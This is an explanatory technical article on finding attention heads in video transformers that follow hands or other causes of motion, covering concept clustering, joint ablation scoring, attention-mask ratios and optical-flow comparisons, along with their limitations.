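# Attention heads that follow a hand or other cause of motion in video transformers: how they are found and what they show

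## Video transformers, attention heads and what it means to follow a hand

A video transformer is a neural network that cuts a video into small blocks, turns each block into a vector, and exchanges information between the vectors through an operation called attention. Engineers use these networks to recognise actions, generate video and predict the effects of a robot's movements. Units called attention heads perform the attention operation in parallel, and a large video model has hundreds of them. In videos of people handling things, some heads attend mainly to the hand and follow it as it moves.

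What makes an object move in a video and which parts of a network affect the model's output are separate questions. The cause of the motion is usually a hand here, but in other videos it may be a robot's gripper or a colliding ball. Answering the second question requires changing parts of the network and checking whether the output changes. A head can attend closely to the hand without affecting the output, and heads that have nothing to do with hands may affect it a great deal. Finding a head that follows the hand is therefore not enough to show that the model has learned what causes the motion and works out the object's path from it.

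### From video to tokens

*VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) cuts a clip into blocks two frames deep and 16 by 16 pixels across, and a learned layer maps each block to one vector, called a token. A clip of T frames, each H pixels high and W pixels wide, therefore yields T/2 × H/16 × W/16 tokens. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) uses blocks of the same size. Its short training clips, 16 frames of 256 × 256 pixels, give 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 tokens, and its longest, 64 frames of 384 × 384 pixels, give 18,432. Video generators first compress the video with a separate network, but a few seconds still take tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

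The grid is coarse compared with a hand. In a 256 × 256 video, a hand that fills a square of 64 × 64 pixels covers 16 of the 256 tokens at each time step, or about 6%. A token at the fingertips may cover some skin, part of the cup's handle and part of the table. Saying that a head attends to "the hand" therefore means that it attends to a small number of these blocks.

### Attention, heads and the residual stream

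The formula for attention comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who designed the transformer for translating text:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for that token. Q, K and V are tables of these vectors, with one row per token, and d is the number of components in a query or key. For a token on the cup, the head computes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the clip, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by √d, and the softmax function turns them into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The head's result for the cup token is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their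 dot product has variance d. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from becoming so large that the softmax enters a region where training hardly changes anything.

Each head has its own matrices, so the heads of one layer can weight the same tokens differently. In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) compare four video encoders (V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE and VideoMAE V2). The version of each that they use has 24 layers of 16 heads, or 384 heads in total.

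*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear description, written for language models, of how heads fit into the rest of the network. Every token has a running sum of vectors, called the residual stream. A head reads from the stream, computes its mix, passes the mix through an output matrix and adds the result back. The heads in a layer do this in parallel, and their outputs add up. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) comes next. It is a small network that also reads from the stream and adds to it, but handles each token separately.

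Attention heads are worth studying because only attention moves information from one token to another. If a model uses the hand's movement to compute the cup's, one or more heads must carry information from the hand's tokens to the cup's, directly or through other tokens.

It is also a reason for care, because after a few layers the vector at the hand's position no longer describes only the hand. Elhage and colleagues note that part of the residual stream often holds information about other tokens. In *V-JEPA 2.1*, Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues (2026) found that V-JEPA 2's feature maps are noisy and show only fragments of local structure. They suspected that the visible tokens could collect information about the whole scene because training scored the model only on hidden parts of the video. When they scored the visible tokens too, a simple readout that segments images by object category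 improved from about 22 to about 34 on the standard overlap measure. In a model trained the older way, a head that attends to a hand token may therefore be fetching information about something other than the hand.

### Why a large attention weight can carry little information

Attention maps, the usual pictures of what a head does, show only the weights. What a token adds to the mix also depends on the length of its value vector. Suppose a head computes its output for some token from just two others:

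| Source token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Object | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |

The attention map is brightest on the hand, but the object contributes five times as much to the head's output. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a vector of length 20 with a weight of 0.1 contributes more than a vector of length 1 with a weight of 1.

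Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this arithmetic into a method. They multiply a token's attention weight by the length of its value vector after it has passed through the head's output matrix, and treat the product as the token's contribution. Earlier work had reported that BERT, a language model, puts very large weights on the marker that separates two passages of text. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker contributed little, because its vector tended to be shorter when its weight was larger (a rank correlation of −0.69 across heads and texts). For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero, and within an average head the lengths varied by only about 22% around their mean. Attention weights are therefore a fair first guide to the contributions of most tokens, though they are badly wrong for a few.

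Video models also have attention sinks, tokens that receive most of the attention of certain heads. Wen and colleagues studied them in the video generator Mochi, where some heads direct most of their attention, from all over the clip, to a single token with an unusually short value vector. Zeroing the output of every such head, about 4% of all heads, left the quality of the generated video intact, but zeroing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, damaged it. The sinks are scattered over the frame, and their positions change from prompt to prompt, so one may well land on a hand by accident. Sinks appeared consistently in Mochi and occasionally in HunyuanVideo, but Wen and colleagues did not see them in Wan or CogVideoX.

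The weights still matter. In Wan, the same researchers copied the attention weights from the generation of a driving car into the generation of a running dog, and the result kept the structure of the car video and did not follow the new prompt. The weighted length is also an incomplete measure of a contribution's effect, because contributions are vectors that can cancel one another, and a short vector may have a large effect on later layers while a long one has none.

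### How the models learn, and which of them predict motion

VideoMAE's training hides 90 to 95% of a video's tokens. An encoder processes the rest, and a decoder reconstructs the hidden pixels, with squared error as the loss. The hidden positions are the same in every frame, because otherwise the model could fill in a patch that barely moves by copying it from the frame before or after. *VideoMAE V2* (2023) uses the same method and adds a second mask to reduce the computation needed for large-scale training. After training, researchers usually discard the decoder and keep the encoder.

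V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 also fill in hidden parts of a video, but they predict representations of those parts. A second network, the predictor, learns to match the vectors that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the full video. This lets the model ignore details nobody could predict, such as the exact place of every leaf on a tree. Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video. V-JEPA 2.1 differs mainly in that it also computes the training loss on visible tokens, and does so at several depths of the encoder.

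Video diffusion models learn to remove noise. *MoRight* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds on a version trained on mixtures of a compressed clip z₀ and random noise ε. Each mixture is (1 − t)z₀ + tε, where t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), and the network learns to estimate the difference ε − z₀. To generate a video, the system starts from pure noise and uses these estimates to remove it gradually from all frames together.

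To classify actions, researchers put a classifier on top of an encoder and train it on labelled clips. Tong and colleagues also adjust the whole encoder, whereas Assran and colleagues keep theirs frozen and train only a small classifier.

Only some of these models predict motion. A diffusion model that receives a single starting image has to generate all the movement that follows. V-JEPA 2-AC, a variant of V-JEPA 2 for robots, predicts the representation of the next frame from past frames, the state of the robot's arm and the commanded action. An action classifier doesn't predict motion, because it receives the complete clip and only has to classify the action in it.

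Masked models fall in between. During training they fill gaps using visible patches, which may come from earlier or later frames, but they can also be run forwards to predict later frames from earlier ones. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) gave V-JEPA the first frames of a video, had its predictor produce the representation of the following ones, and measured how far the prediction was from the actual frames. In pairs of videos where one breaks a law of physics, they picked the one with the larger error as impossible. This was right in 98% of cases on the IntPhys test and 62% on the harder InfLevel, against 50% for guessing on both. VideoMAE V2, tested in the same way, did little better than an untrained network. On collisions, which matter here because one thing sets another moving, a version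 of V-JEPA trained on instructional videos was not significantly better than untrained networks.

Many studies of heads work with the encoder alone. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers and regressors, called probes, to read physical quantities from the frozen encoders of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2. In videos of a single rolling ball, the probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but direction only from about a third of the way through the encoder. The input already shows the ball moving, so these probes test whether the encoder recognizes motion, and a head that helps it do so may play no part in forecasting.

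### Something-Something V2

Much of the work on hands and objects uses the Something-Something videos. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues started the collection because a single frame was enough to guess the label in many action datasets (*The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, 2017). They gave crowd workers captions with blanks, such as "dropping something into something", and the workers chose the objects and filmed themselves doing the action. The first version had 108,499 clips of about four seconds each. Qualcomm's *Something-Something v. 2 Dataset* lists 220,847 clips of 174 actions from more than 1,300 people, with 168,913 of the clips for training.

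Several of the actions come in opposite pairs, such as pushing something from left to right and from right to left, which a model can't distinguish by the objects or the room. Yang and colleagues built a test from such clips in which a linear classifier uses the encoder's features to predict whether the action moved the object left or right. Joseph and colleagues are more cautious about the full set of 174 labels. They think a model could in principle predict these correctly from single frames or brief local cues.

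A simpler problem with using the dataset to study how a head responds to a hand is that the hand and the object often move together. When a person pushes a cup to the right, both move to the right. A network could identify the cup's direction from the hand alone, or the hand's direction from the cup alone, and score equally well. The two motions are less closely linked in some classes. A thrown object keeps moving after the hand lets go, and in another class a person pokes something "so lightly that it doesn't or almost doesn't move". V-JEPA 2's training data included about 168,000 Something-Something clips.

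### Three meanings of "causal"

The word "causal" turns up in this literature in three senses, sometimes within a few lines of one another.

A "cause of motion" may be a cause in the scene, meaning whatever makes the object move in the filmed world. Liu and colleagues call a pushing hand's movement active motion and the pushed object's movement passive motion. To label their training videos, they used a vision-language model to identify the active and passive objects and a segmentation model to outline them in the first frame. Each point keeps its label for the rest of the clip, so a hand that pushes a ball and then only trails behind it counts as active throughout.

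Their training method shows that a learned connection between hand and object need not follow the direction of cause and effect. They gave the model only one of the two motions, chosen at random, and trained it to generate the video with both. The model can produce the teapot's movement from the hand's, or a plausible hand movement from the teapot's. It can do the latter because the teapot's path is good evidence of what the hand did, even though the teapot doesn't move the hand. Information inside a network may therefore flow in either direction between hand and object.

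A cause in the model, unlike a cause in the video, is a part of the network that changes the output when altered. Joseph and colleagues write that recognising motion direction depends causally on certain attention heads, meaning that the readout of direction became much worse when they suppressed those heads' local attention. This finding is about an encoder, and it would hold even if nothing in the videos had caused anything.

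The causal mask is an engineering device that prevents tokens from attending to later positions. Vaswani and colleagues set the scores of those positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. In V-JEPA 2-AC the mask works in blocks, so a patch can attend to everything in its own time step and in earlier ones. Assran and colleagues introduce this model with a remark on the causal effect of an agent's actions. Two sentences later, they call the predictor "frame-causal", which refers to the mask.

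VideoMAE's encoder and the diffusion models that Wen and colleagues describe have no such mask, so a cup token from the first frame can attend to the hand in the last one. With a mask, information can only flow forwards in time, but a head can still attend to things in earlier frames that don't cause the motion, such as the table or the hand's shadow.

### Five claims about a head

"This head follows the hand" can mean at least five things, listed here from easiest to hardest to support.

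1. **The head looks at the hand.** In plain terms, it puts larger attention weights on hand tokens than their number would lead one to expect. For the hand that covers 6% of the frame, evenly spread attention already gives 6%. Even a large excess can have a dull explanation. Wen and colleagues found that attention in video generators goes mostly to neighbours in space and time, and a head that simply attends to the surroundings of the cup will light up the hand as soon as the fingers touch it.

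2. **The head follows the hand over time.** Its attention or its features stay on the hand while the hand crosses the frame. Researchers who grouped a video model's features by similarity have found heads of this sort. A preference for one fixed spot in the picture cannot produce the pattern, though a preference for skin or for whatever moves most can.

3. **The head passes on information about the hand.** What it writes into the residual stream has to contain something about the hand, such as its position or direction. Here the value vectors count as well as the weights. In the example of 0.8 and 0.2, the head meets the first claim easily and may fail this one; a head with modest weights on long hand vectors may do the reverse.

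4. **The predicted motion of the object depends on the head.** If someone removes or replaces the head's output, the prediction changes, and by more than it does after the same treatment of randomly chosen heads. This is a cause in the model. In a study of an encoder with a probe on top, "prediction" means the readout of a movement that the clip already shows, and the claim shrinks accordingly.

5. **The dependence holds when the hand really moves the object, and not merely when the two appear together.** Suppose that a ball rolls across a table while a hand happens to glide along beside it. If the head matters as much to the ball's predicted path there as it does when the hand pushes the ball, the model is relying on the company the ball keeps. Ordinary clips of people handling things can hardly separate the two cases, and it takes videos in which someone has altered the hand, or its contact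 with the object, to tell them apart. Joseph and colleagues state outright that their experiments on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2 did not isolate the dynamics of contact.

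## Finding hand-following heads by grouping a model's features

Researchers noticed early on that attention in video models tends to focus on hands. *Video Action Transformer Network* (Girdhar, Carreira and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that finds the people in a film clip and classifies what each is doing. A convolutional network turns the clip into a grid of features, and a small transformer uses the vector for one person as the query and the whole grid as keys and values. The training labels were boxes around people and the names of their actions, with no labels for hands, but the attention maps still highlighted hands and faces, as well as things the person was using, such as a coffee mug or a vacuum cleaner. The pattern also appears in recent models. In *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (2026), a video diffusion transformer infers which action took place between two frames, and its attention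 often concentrates on moving agents, handled objects and the area around a hand or gripper.

The attention maps from 2018 can't be traced to a particular head because Girdhar and colleagues averaged the two heads of the last layer. But they also inspected the keys head by head, and found that the keys in one head were similar for all the people in a scene, while those in another differed for each person. A head's keys can therefore show what it distinguishes, even without its attention weights.

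Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, turned this into a systematic search. Their algorithm, Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD), groups the features inside each head and looks for groups that recur from video to video, which they call concepts. It finds concepts without labels, so a person has to look at each one afterwards to decide whether it is "hand", "container" or nothing recognisable. VTCD was the first method of its kind for video transformers, and its findings about hands are early and come from a small number of videos.

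### Cutting a head's keys into regions

VTCD handles one head at a time. It runs the model on a set of videos and stores the head's key for every token. Kowal and colleagues focused on keys because earlier work had found that keys form more meaningful clusters than queries or values.

The algorithm then cuts each video into regions with SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), a variant of k-means. SLIC groups tokens that have similar keys and lie close together in space and time. It also removes stray fragments so that each region is connected. Kowal and colleagues, who call these regions tubelets, asked for 12 per video. If the head's keys distinguish a hand from its surroundings, one of the tubelets may be a tube that follows the hand's path through the clip.

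Each tubelet is then summarised by a single vector:

T = GAP(B ⊙ Z)

Z holds the keys, and B is a set of masks with a 1 for every token inside a tubelet and a 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and GAP (global average pooling) takes the mean over space and time.

Earlier methods for images divided the picture itself into regions of similar colour or random crops. A video has far more possible pieces than an image, and regions of similar colour may not match anything the head distinguishes. For example, a hand resting on a wooden table may be nearly the same colour as the wood.

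### Grouping the regions into concepts

With 30 videos and 12 regions in each, a head has about 360 tubelets. The algorithm stacks their vectors in a table T, with one row per tubelet and one column per component of the key. It then approximates T as the product of two smaller tables, T ≈ WC. Each row of C is the centre of one concept, and W records how strongly each tubelet belongs to each concept.

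Non-negative matrix factorization, the usual method for this, requires every entry in all three tables to be zero or more. Transformer features include negative numbers, so Kowal and colleagues used a variant called convex non-negative matrix factorization. It sets W = TG, which makes each column of W a weighted average of the columns of T, and solves

(G\*, C\*) = argmin ‖T − TGC‖², with G ≥ 0 and C ≥ 0.

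The weights in G and the centres in C must be non-negative, but T and W may contain negative entries. The elbow method sets the number of concepts by adding clusters until another one brings little improvement.

A concept is a collection of tubelets from different videos, each with a mask that shows its location. If one concept's tubelets consistently fall on hands across clips, the head is a candidate hand-following head.

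### Why masking one concept at a time fails

Searching every head produces many concepts, so Kowal and colleagues also ranked them by their effect on the model's output. Setting the features inside one concept's mask to zero hardly changes a transformer's performance, because transformers tolerate small disturbances in their attention layers. The drop in performance is therefore a poor measure of a concept's effect in transformers, although it works for convolutional networks.

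Suppose that concepts A and B, in different heads, both carry the information that a hand has let go of a cup, and that the model's accuracy is 80% with either or both present and 40% with neither. Masking only A or only B leaves accuracy at 80%, so each looks as useless as a third concept, X, that has nothing to do with the task.

Kowal and colleagues therefore mask many concepts at once, across all layers and heads, and repeat this with thousands of random sets. They call the method Concept Randomized Importance Sampling (CRIS). The score of concept cᵢ is

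sᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ [D(ỹ, y) − D(ŷₖ, y)] · 1[cᵢ ∈ Cₖ]

Here y is the correct answer, ỹ is the model's normal output, ŷₖ is its output with the k-th random set Cₖ masked, and K is the number of sets. D measures performance, and the last factor is 1 if the set contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. For most of the rankings, D was the loss from the model's own training, which rises as performance falls, so the subtraction must be reversed. K was 4,000 for most models and 8,000 for one whose scores settled more slowly.

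In the example, suppose each set contains each concept with a probability of one half. A and B are both masked in a quarter of the sets, so each scores 40 × 1/4 = 10 points. X is masked together with both in an eighth of the sets, so it scores 40 × 1/8 = 5. A and B now rank above X. X still scores above zero because it is credited with part of the effect whenever it is masked alongside the other two, so the order of the scores is more informative than their size. Yang and colleagues later ranked whole heads by a similar joint ablation.

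To test the ranking, Kowal and colleagues removed concepts from most to least important and measured the drop in performance. A good ranking makes performance collapse early, which gives a low summary score. On VideoMAE, random crops of the video combined with one-at-a-time masking scored 0.240. Switching to CRIS lowered this to 0.157, and replacing the crops with tubelets lowered it to 0.094. A gradient-based ranking did about as well as CRIS on a model for tracking objects, but much worse on VideoMAE.

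### What the search found in four models

Kowal and colleagues applied VTCD to every head of four models, with 30 randomly chosen videos per run:

| Model | Training |
|---|---|
| TCOW | Tracking objects that other objects hide, in computer-generated scenes |
| VideoMAE, supervised | Classifying actions in Something-Something V2 |
| VideoMAE, self-supervised | Filling in hidden parts of Something-Something V2 clips |
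| InternVideo | Matching videos and images with text |

They then searched for concepts that several models share, which they named Rosetta concepts. Two concepts from different models count as similar if their masks cover the same parts of the same videos. For D models the score is the volume that all D masks cover, divided by the volume that at least one of them covers:

R = |B¹ ∩ … ∩ Bᴰ| / |B¹ ∪ … ∪ Bᴰ|

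The researchers kept only the most important 15% of each model's concepts and discarded combinations with an overlap of less than 15%. For two actions, rolling something across a flat surface and dropping something behind something, 40 combinations of concepts from all four models remained. Their average overlap was 17.1%, compared with 0.6% for all possible combinations. The gap is large, but part of it comes from the selection, and 17.1% is only just above the cut-off. The four models divide up the videos in related ways, but the boundaries of their concepts differ.

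In early layers, the shared concepts mostly marked positions in space and time, regardless of what was there. In the middle layers, all four models had concepts that followed individual objects, and every model except TCOW had concepts that followed hands. One of those three, VideoMAE, is self-supervised, so a model can develop a hand concept without action labels.

The most obvious explanation for the exception is that TCOW's training scenes contained randomly placed and moving synthetic objects and probably no hands. The comparison can't confirm this because TCOW also had a different task from the other three models and needs an outline of the object to be tracked as part of its input.

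Deeper layers had concepts for events. In three models, a concept marked the container before anything fell into it, and in two, a concept followed the object in the hand until it was dropped. Such a concept would help a model predict when the object will start to fall, though none of these experiments tested that.

For the action "dropping something into something", the most important concept in the supervised VideoMAE covered the object until its release, then both the object and the container. In one passage, Kowal and colleagues say it also covered the hand. The second most important concept covered a ring around the container but not the object, and the third stayed in one place in the picture. None of the three covered the hand alone, so the hand seems to have mattered to this classification mostly as part of the dropping event.

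Kowal and colleagues identified the hand concepts by looking at the clusters and describing what they saw. For objects, they also compared the concepts with true outlines. In TCOW, the best-matching concept overlapped with containers by 73.8%, close to the 78.2% for the model's own trained output. For the object that TCOW was tracking, the overlap was 19.2% for the best-matching concept and 36.8% for the trained output. So even in a model built to follow an object, the best cluster of keys can outline that object poorly. Without a similar measurement for the hand concepts, it is unknown how closely they fit real hands.

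### Removing the least important heads

CRIS can also score entire heads. Kowal and colleagues used it to rank the heads of the supervised VideoMAE on training clips of six actions in which something spills or overflows. They then removed the lowest-ranked heads and tested the model on other clips.

| Heads removed | Accuracy on the six actions | Computation (billions of operations) |
|---|---|---|
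| None | 37.1% | 180.5 |
| 33% | 41.4% | 121.5 |
| 50% | 37.8% | 91.1 |

Removing a third of the model's heads made it better at classifying these actions. Kowal and colleagues think the removed heads carried irrelevant information that had confused the classification. Those heads may still matter for the other 168 actions in the dataset. The pruned model was compared only with the full model, not with one that had lost as many random heads, so the table alone can't show how much of the gain is due to the ranking. In the separate test with concepts, the CRIS order did far better than a random order.

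### Why a hand concept is not attention to the hand

VTCD clusters only a head's keys, but the head's attention also depends on its queries. Suppose a head's keys have two components, with (3, 0) for the hand and (0, 3) for the table. A clustering algorithm will separate the two. If the cup's query is (2, 0), the attention formula gives the hand 99% of the weight and the table 1%. If the query is (−2, 0), the weights are reversed, although the keys, and therefore the clusters, are the same. Finding a hand concept shows that the head's features distinguish hands from other things, but scores based on the attention weights are needed to determine whether tokens on the cup attend to the hand.

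An earlier layer, rather than the head itself, may have separated hands from the rest. The head computes its keys from the residual stream, so if an earlier layer has already encoded hands there, the keys of many later heads can contain a cluster for hands even if those heads don't use it.

The importance scores only measure how much masking harms classification or, for TCOW, the outlining of an object, so a concept can be important for recognising a drop but irrelevant to predicting one. Masking also deletes all of the head's features in the region, and these may contain information about other parts of the scene.

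Kowal and colleagues list three limitations. First, researchers have to set SLIC's compactness manually, trading smooth, regular regions against ones that fit the features closely. The team used 0.01 for TCOW, 0.1 for both versions of VideoMAE and 0.15 for InternVideo. Second, compact regions make it hard to capture anything spread across the picture. Two separate hands can still belong to one concept as two tubelets, but a pattern made up of a hand and its effect on the far side of a table is likely to be split. Third, the search for shared concepts becomes computationally demanding as the number of models grows.

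### What later work has added

A feature can follow a hand without containing any information about motion. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, show this with DINOv2, an image model that processes each frame separately. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each token's vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. One feature responded to clips of something being pushed off a table, and its activity was concentrated on the pushing hand. Because DINOv2 can't compare frames, the feature must have responded to the hand's appearance in each frame.

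Dictionary features belong to a whole layer rather than to single heads, and they are unstable over time. A feature for a hand pushing an object might be active in one frame, vanish in the next and return two frames later. The average correlation between neighbouring frames fell from 0.435 in DINOv2's own features to 0.277 in the dictionary's. Adding a training term that rewards consistency over time and dividing the dictionary into broad and fine features raised it to 0.462 in the best case.

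*Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich, 2026) presents a way to tell the two kinds of feature apart. The test uses 3,000 videos of a white ball on a grey background, with starting points, some outside the picture, chosen so that every visible position is equally likely at every moment. A feature that depends only on the ball's position then has the same expected activity throughout the clip, and its expected covariance with speed, direction or acceleration is zero. If the measured covariance differs reliably from zero, the feature must use information from more than the current frame. In the last layer, 70% of the vector components in self-supervised VideoMAE passed this test, as did 29% in V-JEPA 2 and none in DINOv2.

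Video models therefore contain features that depend on motion, at least for a lone ball. It is less clear how much these features matter for recognising actions. Li and colleagues erased the motion features that a sparse autoencoder had found and measured accuracy on Something-Something V2. In a VideoMAE fine-tuned on that dataset, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 57.2%. Erasing the same number of features with no detectable link to motion lowered it only to 60.2%. In V-JEPA 2, erasing the motion features lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 57.8%, but erasing the features without such a link lowered it more, to 54.0%.

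Other researchers have tried to start by separating motion from appearance. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words*, object that when VTCD highlights a baseball player, nobody can tell whether the twist of the body, the jersey or the field led to the classification. Their system, DANCE, makes a classifier work through separate concepts for sequences of body poses, objects and scenes. In a user study, more than 70% of the responses rated its explanations better than VTCD's. *TraCE* (2026) uses optical flow to measure the paths of moving points, then groups those paths. Both methods describe movement more directly than VTCD does, but they take their motion concepts from the videos and not from the model's features, so they can't be used to find heads. Joseph and colleagues, whose co-authors include Kowal, argue that earlier work, including VTCD, can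 show concepts that unfold over time but doesn't establish how the network represents them.

There is better support for searching head by head. *Denoise to Track* (2025) reports that heads in video diffusion transformers specialise. Some match the same point across frames, some respond to the kind of object, and others respond to position. The heads kept these roles across videos with different content and motion, and the tracking method built on this finding uses the features of the single most effective head in a layer. With roles this stable, a hand-following head found on a few dozen clips is likely to behave the same way on new ones.

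## Scoring every head against hand masks and measured motion

Attention weights, unlike clusters of keys, show which tokens attend to the hand, and researchers use them to score heads in two ways. The first score is the share of a head's attention that lands on the hand. The second treats attention between two frames as an estimate of where things moved and compares it with the measured motion. A head can score high on one and low on the other because they measure different things.

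### Attention inside the hand mask

The first score requires a mask, the set of tokens that the hand covers. A segmentation tool outlines the hand in pixels, and a rule such as "at least half covered" converts the outline into tokens. Let H be the hand's tokens, N the number of tokens the head can attend to, and Q the tokens whose attention the researcher wants to measure. If Aᵢⱼ is the weight that token i gives token j, then

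mass = (1/|Q|) Σ Aᵢⱼ, summed over i in Q and j in H

ratio = mass / (|H|/N)

If a hand covers 10 of the 196 patches in a 14 × 14 frame, it takes up 5.1% of the frame. If it receives 30% of the attention from the tokens in Q, the ratio is 0.30/0.051 = 5.9. Evenly spread attention gives a ratio of 1, however large the hand is.

The ratio is unstable when the hand is very small. If the mask has two patches and 5% of the attention lands on one of them by chance, the ratio is 4.9. Averaging the attention masses and the areas over many clips before dividing is safer. When a head attends across the whole clip, H and N must also cover the whole clip.

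*GazeFlow* (Zhao, Lin and Zhu, 2026) predicts where the wearer of a head-mounted camera is looking. V-JEPA 2 encodes the video, and a second network of six blocks with eight heads each generates the gaze path. In each block, one token per frame represents the gaze and attends to that frame's 256 video tokens. Zhao, Lin and Zhu used segmentation tools to outline the hands and the handled object in cooking videos. They then plotted the 48 heads by the share of attention each put on the hand and on the object, without dividing by the area of either. The average head put 4.5% of its attention on the hand and 22.6% on the object. Some heads were above average for the hand, some for the object and some for both.

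"Hand-focused" means more focused on the hand than the average head. If hands covered 2% of the picture, 4.5% of attention would be more than twice what they would get if attention were spread evenly, but if they covered 10%, it would be less than half. Attention also varied with the action. During cutting, putting, taking and turning, 25–50% of the heads' attention fell on the object in every layer, while during opening and closing most of it fell on the background. Zhao and colleagues point out that people open and close fixtures such as drawers and lids. A mask that missed part of the drawer would also increase the share of attention counted as background.

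The gaze-prediction task further limits the conclusions. People tend to look at what they are handling, so attending to hands and objects can help a network predict gaze even if it can't predict where an object will go.

Attention sinks can distort the ratio in both directions. If a head puts 80% of its attention on a single background token, 6% on the ten hand tokens and the rest elsewhere, its ratio is 1.2, so it seems to barely favor the hand. Without the sink, the hand receives 6 of the remaining 20 percentage points, and the ratio is almost 6. If the sink is instead on the hand and the head spreads the other 20% evenly, the ratio is about 16 with the sink and 1 without it. Researchers can report the ratio with and without sinks, and recompute it with each attention weight multiplied by the length of its token's value vector.

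### Comparing attention with optical flow

The second score comes from work on motion transfer, where a system generates a new video that copies the movement in a reference video. Jung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads*, built such a system, called HALO, on the video generator CogVideoX. For each head, they compute the attention M from the patches of one frame to those of another. If g(i) is the position of patch i on the grid, the displacement that the head implies for it is

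D(i) = g(argmaxⱼ Mᵢⱼ) − g(i)

This is the step from the patch to the place in the other frame that receives its largest weight. A second version uses all the weights and gives an average step:

D̄(i) = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ (g(j) − g(i))

The reference is optical flow F, which a separate network called RAFT estimates from the video. Jung and colleagues compare the directions of D and F by cosine similarity, D·F/(|D||F|), which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. They average it over all patches and frames, and also compute a correlation, which also depends on the lengths of the steps.

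Suppose a patch on a cup is in column 5, row 8. In the next frame, the head gives 70% of its attention to column 7, row 8, 20% to the patch just below that, and 10% to the cup's old position. The first formula gives a displacement of (2, 0), and the second gives (1.8, 0.2). If the cup moved 32 pixels to the right and 8 down, and each patch is 16 pixels wide and tall, the flow is (2, 0.5) in patches. The cosine with the flow is 0.97 for the first formula and 0.99 for the second.

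The averaged version can mislead when attention is diffuse. On a 14 × 14 grid, perfectly even attention averages to the centre, at column 7.5, row 7.5. For a patch in column 4, row 7, the implied displacement is (3.5, 0.5). If the cup there is moving right, the cosine is 0.99, even though the head has not matched anything. If the cup were moving right in column 11 instead, the same head would score −0.99, so the error cancels out only if the clips contain as many movements away from the centre as towards it. The argmax version doesn't have this bias, but it always selects a patch, even if the top patch has 0.6% of the attention and the average patch has 0.5%.

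The score therefore needs to be paired with a measure of how concentrated the attention is, such as the largest weight or the entropy, −Σ A log A, which is highest when attention is even. Concentration alone isn't evidence of motion tracking. Jung and colleagues use low entropy to find heads that preserve the layout of a scene. In these heads, each patch attends mostly to itself and its surroundings.

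When the camera pans, the background dominates the average because it fills most of the frame, so the score should include only patches on the hand or the object. Patches can also be too coarse to capture small hand movements. A finger that moves six pixels may stay within its patch, in which case the argmax displacement is zero. HALO loses fine facial movements for the same reason.

A more basic limitation is that the displacement score favors heads that match a thing with itself. Suppose a hand two patches to the left of a cup pushes it, and both move one patch to the right. A head that matches the cup with itself gives a displacement of +1 and a cosine of 1. A head that connects the cup with the hand points from the cup's old position to the hand's new one, one patch to the left. Its cosine is −1, the worst possible score, even though it links the cup to the cause of its motion. If the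 hand had pulled the cup from the right, the same head would have scored 1. Optical flow can therefore show that a head follows the hand from frame to frame, but detecting attention from the cup to the hand requires the mask ratio.

### Motion heads in video generators

Jung and colleagues selected their motion heads by the shape of their attention maps and used optical flow only as a later check. They classed heads that mostly connect matching positions in different frames as temporal, and heads that stay within a frame as spatial. The temporal heads agreed with the flow better than the spatial heads did, both in CogVideoX and in a second generator, Wan.

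The researchers then tested whether these heads were useful for copying motion. HALO adjusts the noise from which the new video starts until the displacements in the new video resemble those in the reference. Its score for following the reference motion was 66.2 with the temporal heads, 63.1 with all heads and 53.6 with the spatial heads. The advantage over the spatial heads is large, but the 3-point advantage over all heads is less secure, because the score fell to 50.1 or 56.0 when the researchers changed the number of optimisation steps from 12 to 10 or 15.

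Even the temporal heads sometimes matched a patch with something that only looked similar, which placed the movement of an animal or a car in the background. When following a hand, they are likely to confuse it with the other hand, a forearm or a wooden table of similar colour. To correct such mismatches, HALO takes the four patches with the largest weights and chooses the best match according to other features of the model. The motion score dropped to 45.2 with 10 candidates and to 39.6 with 20, so the weights contained little usable information about motion beyond the first few patches.

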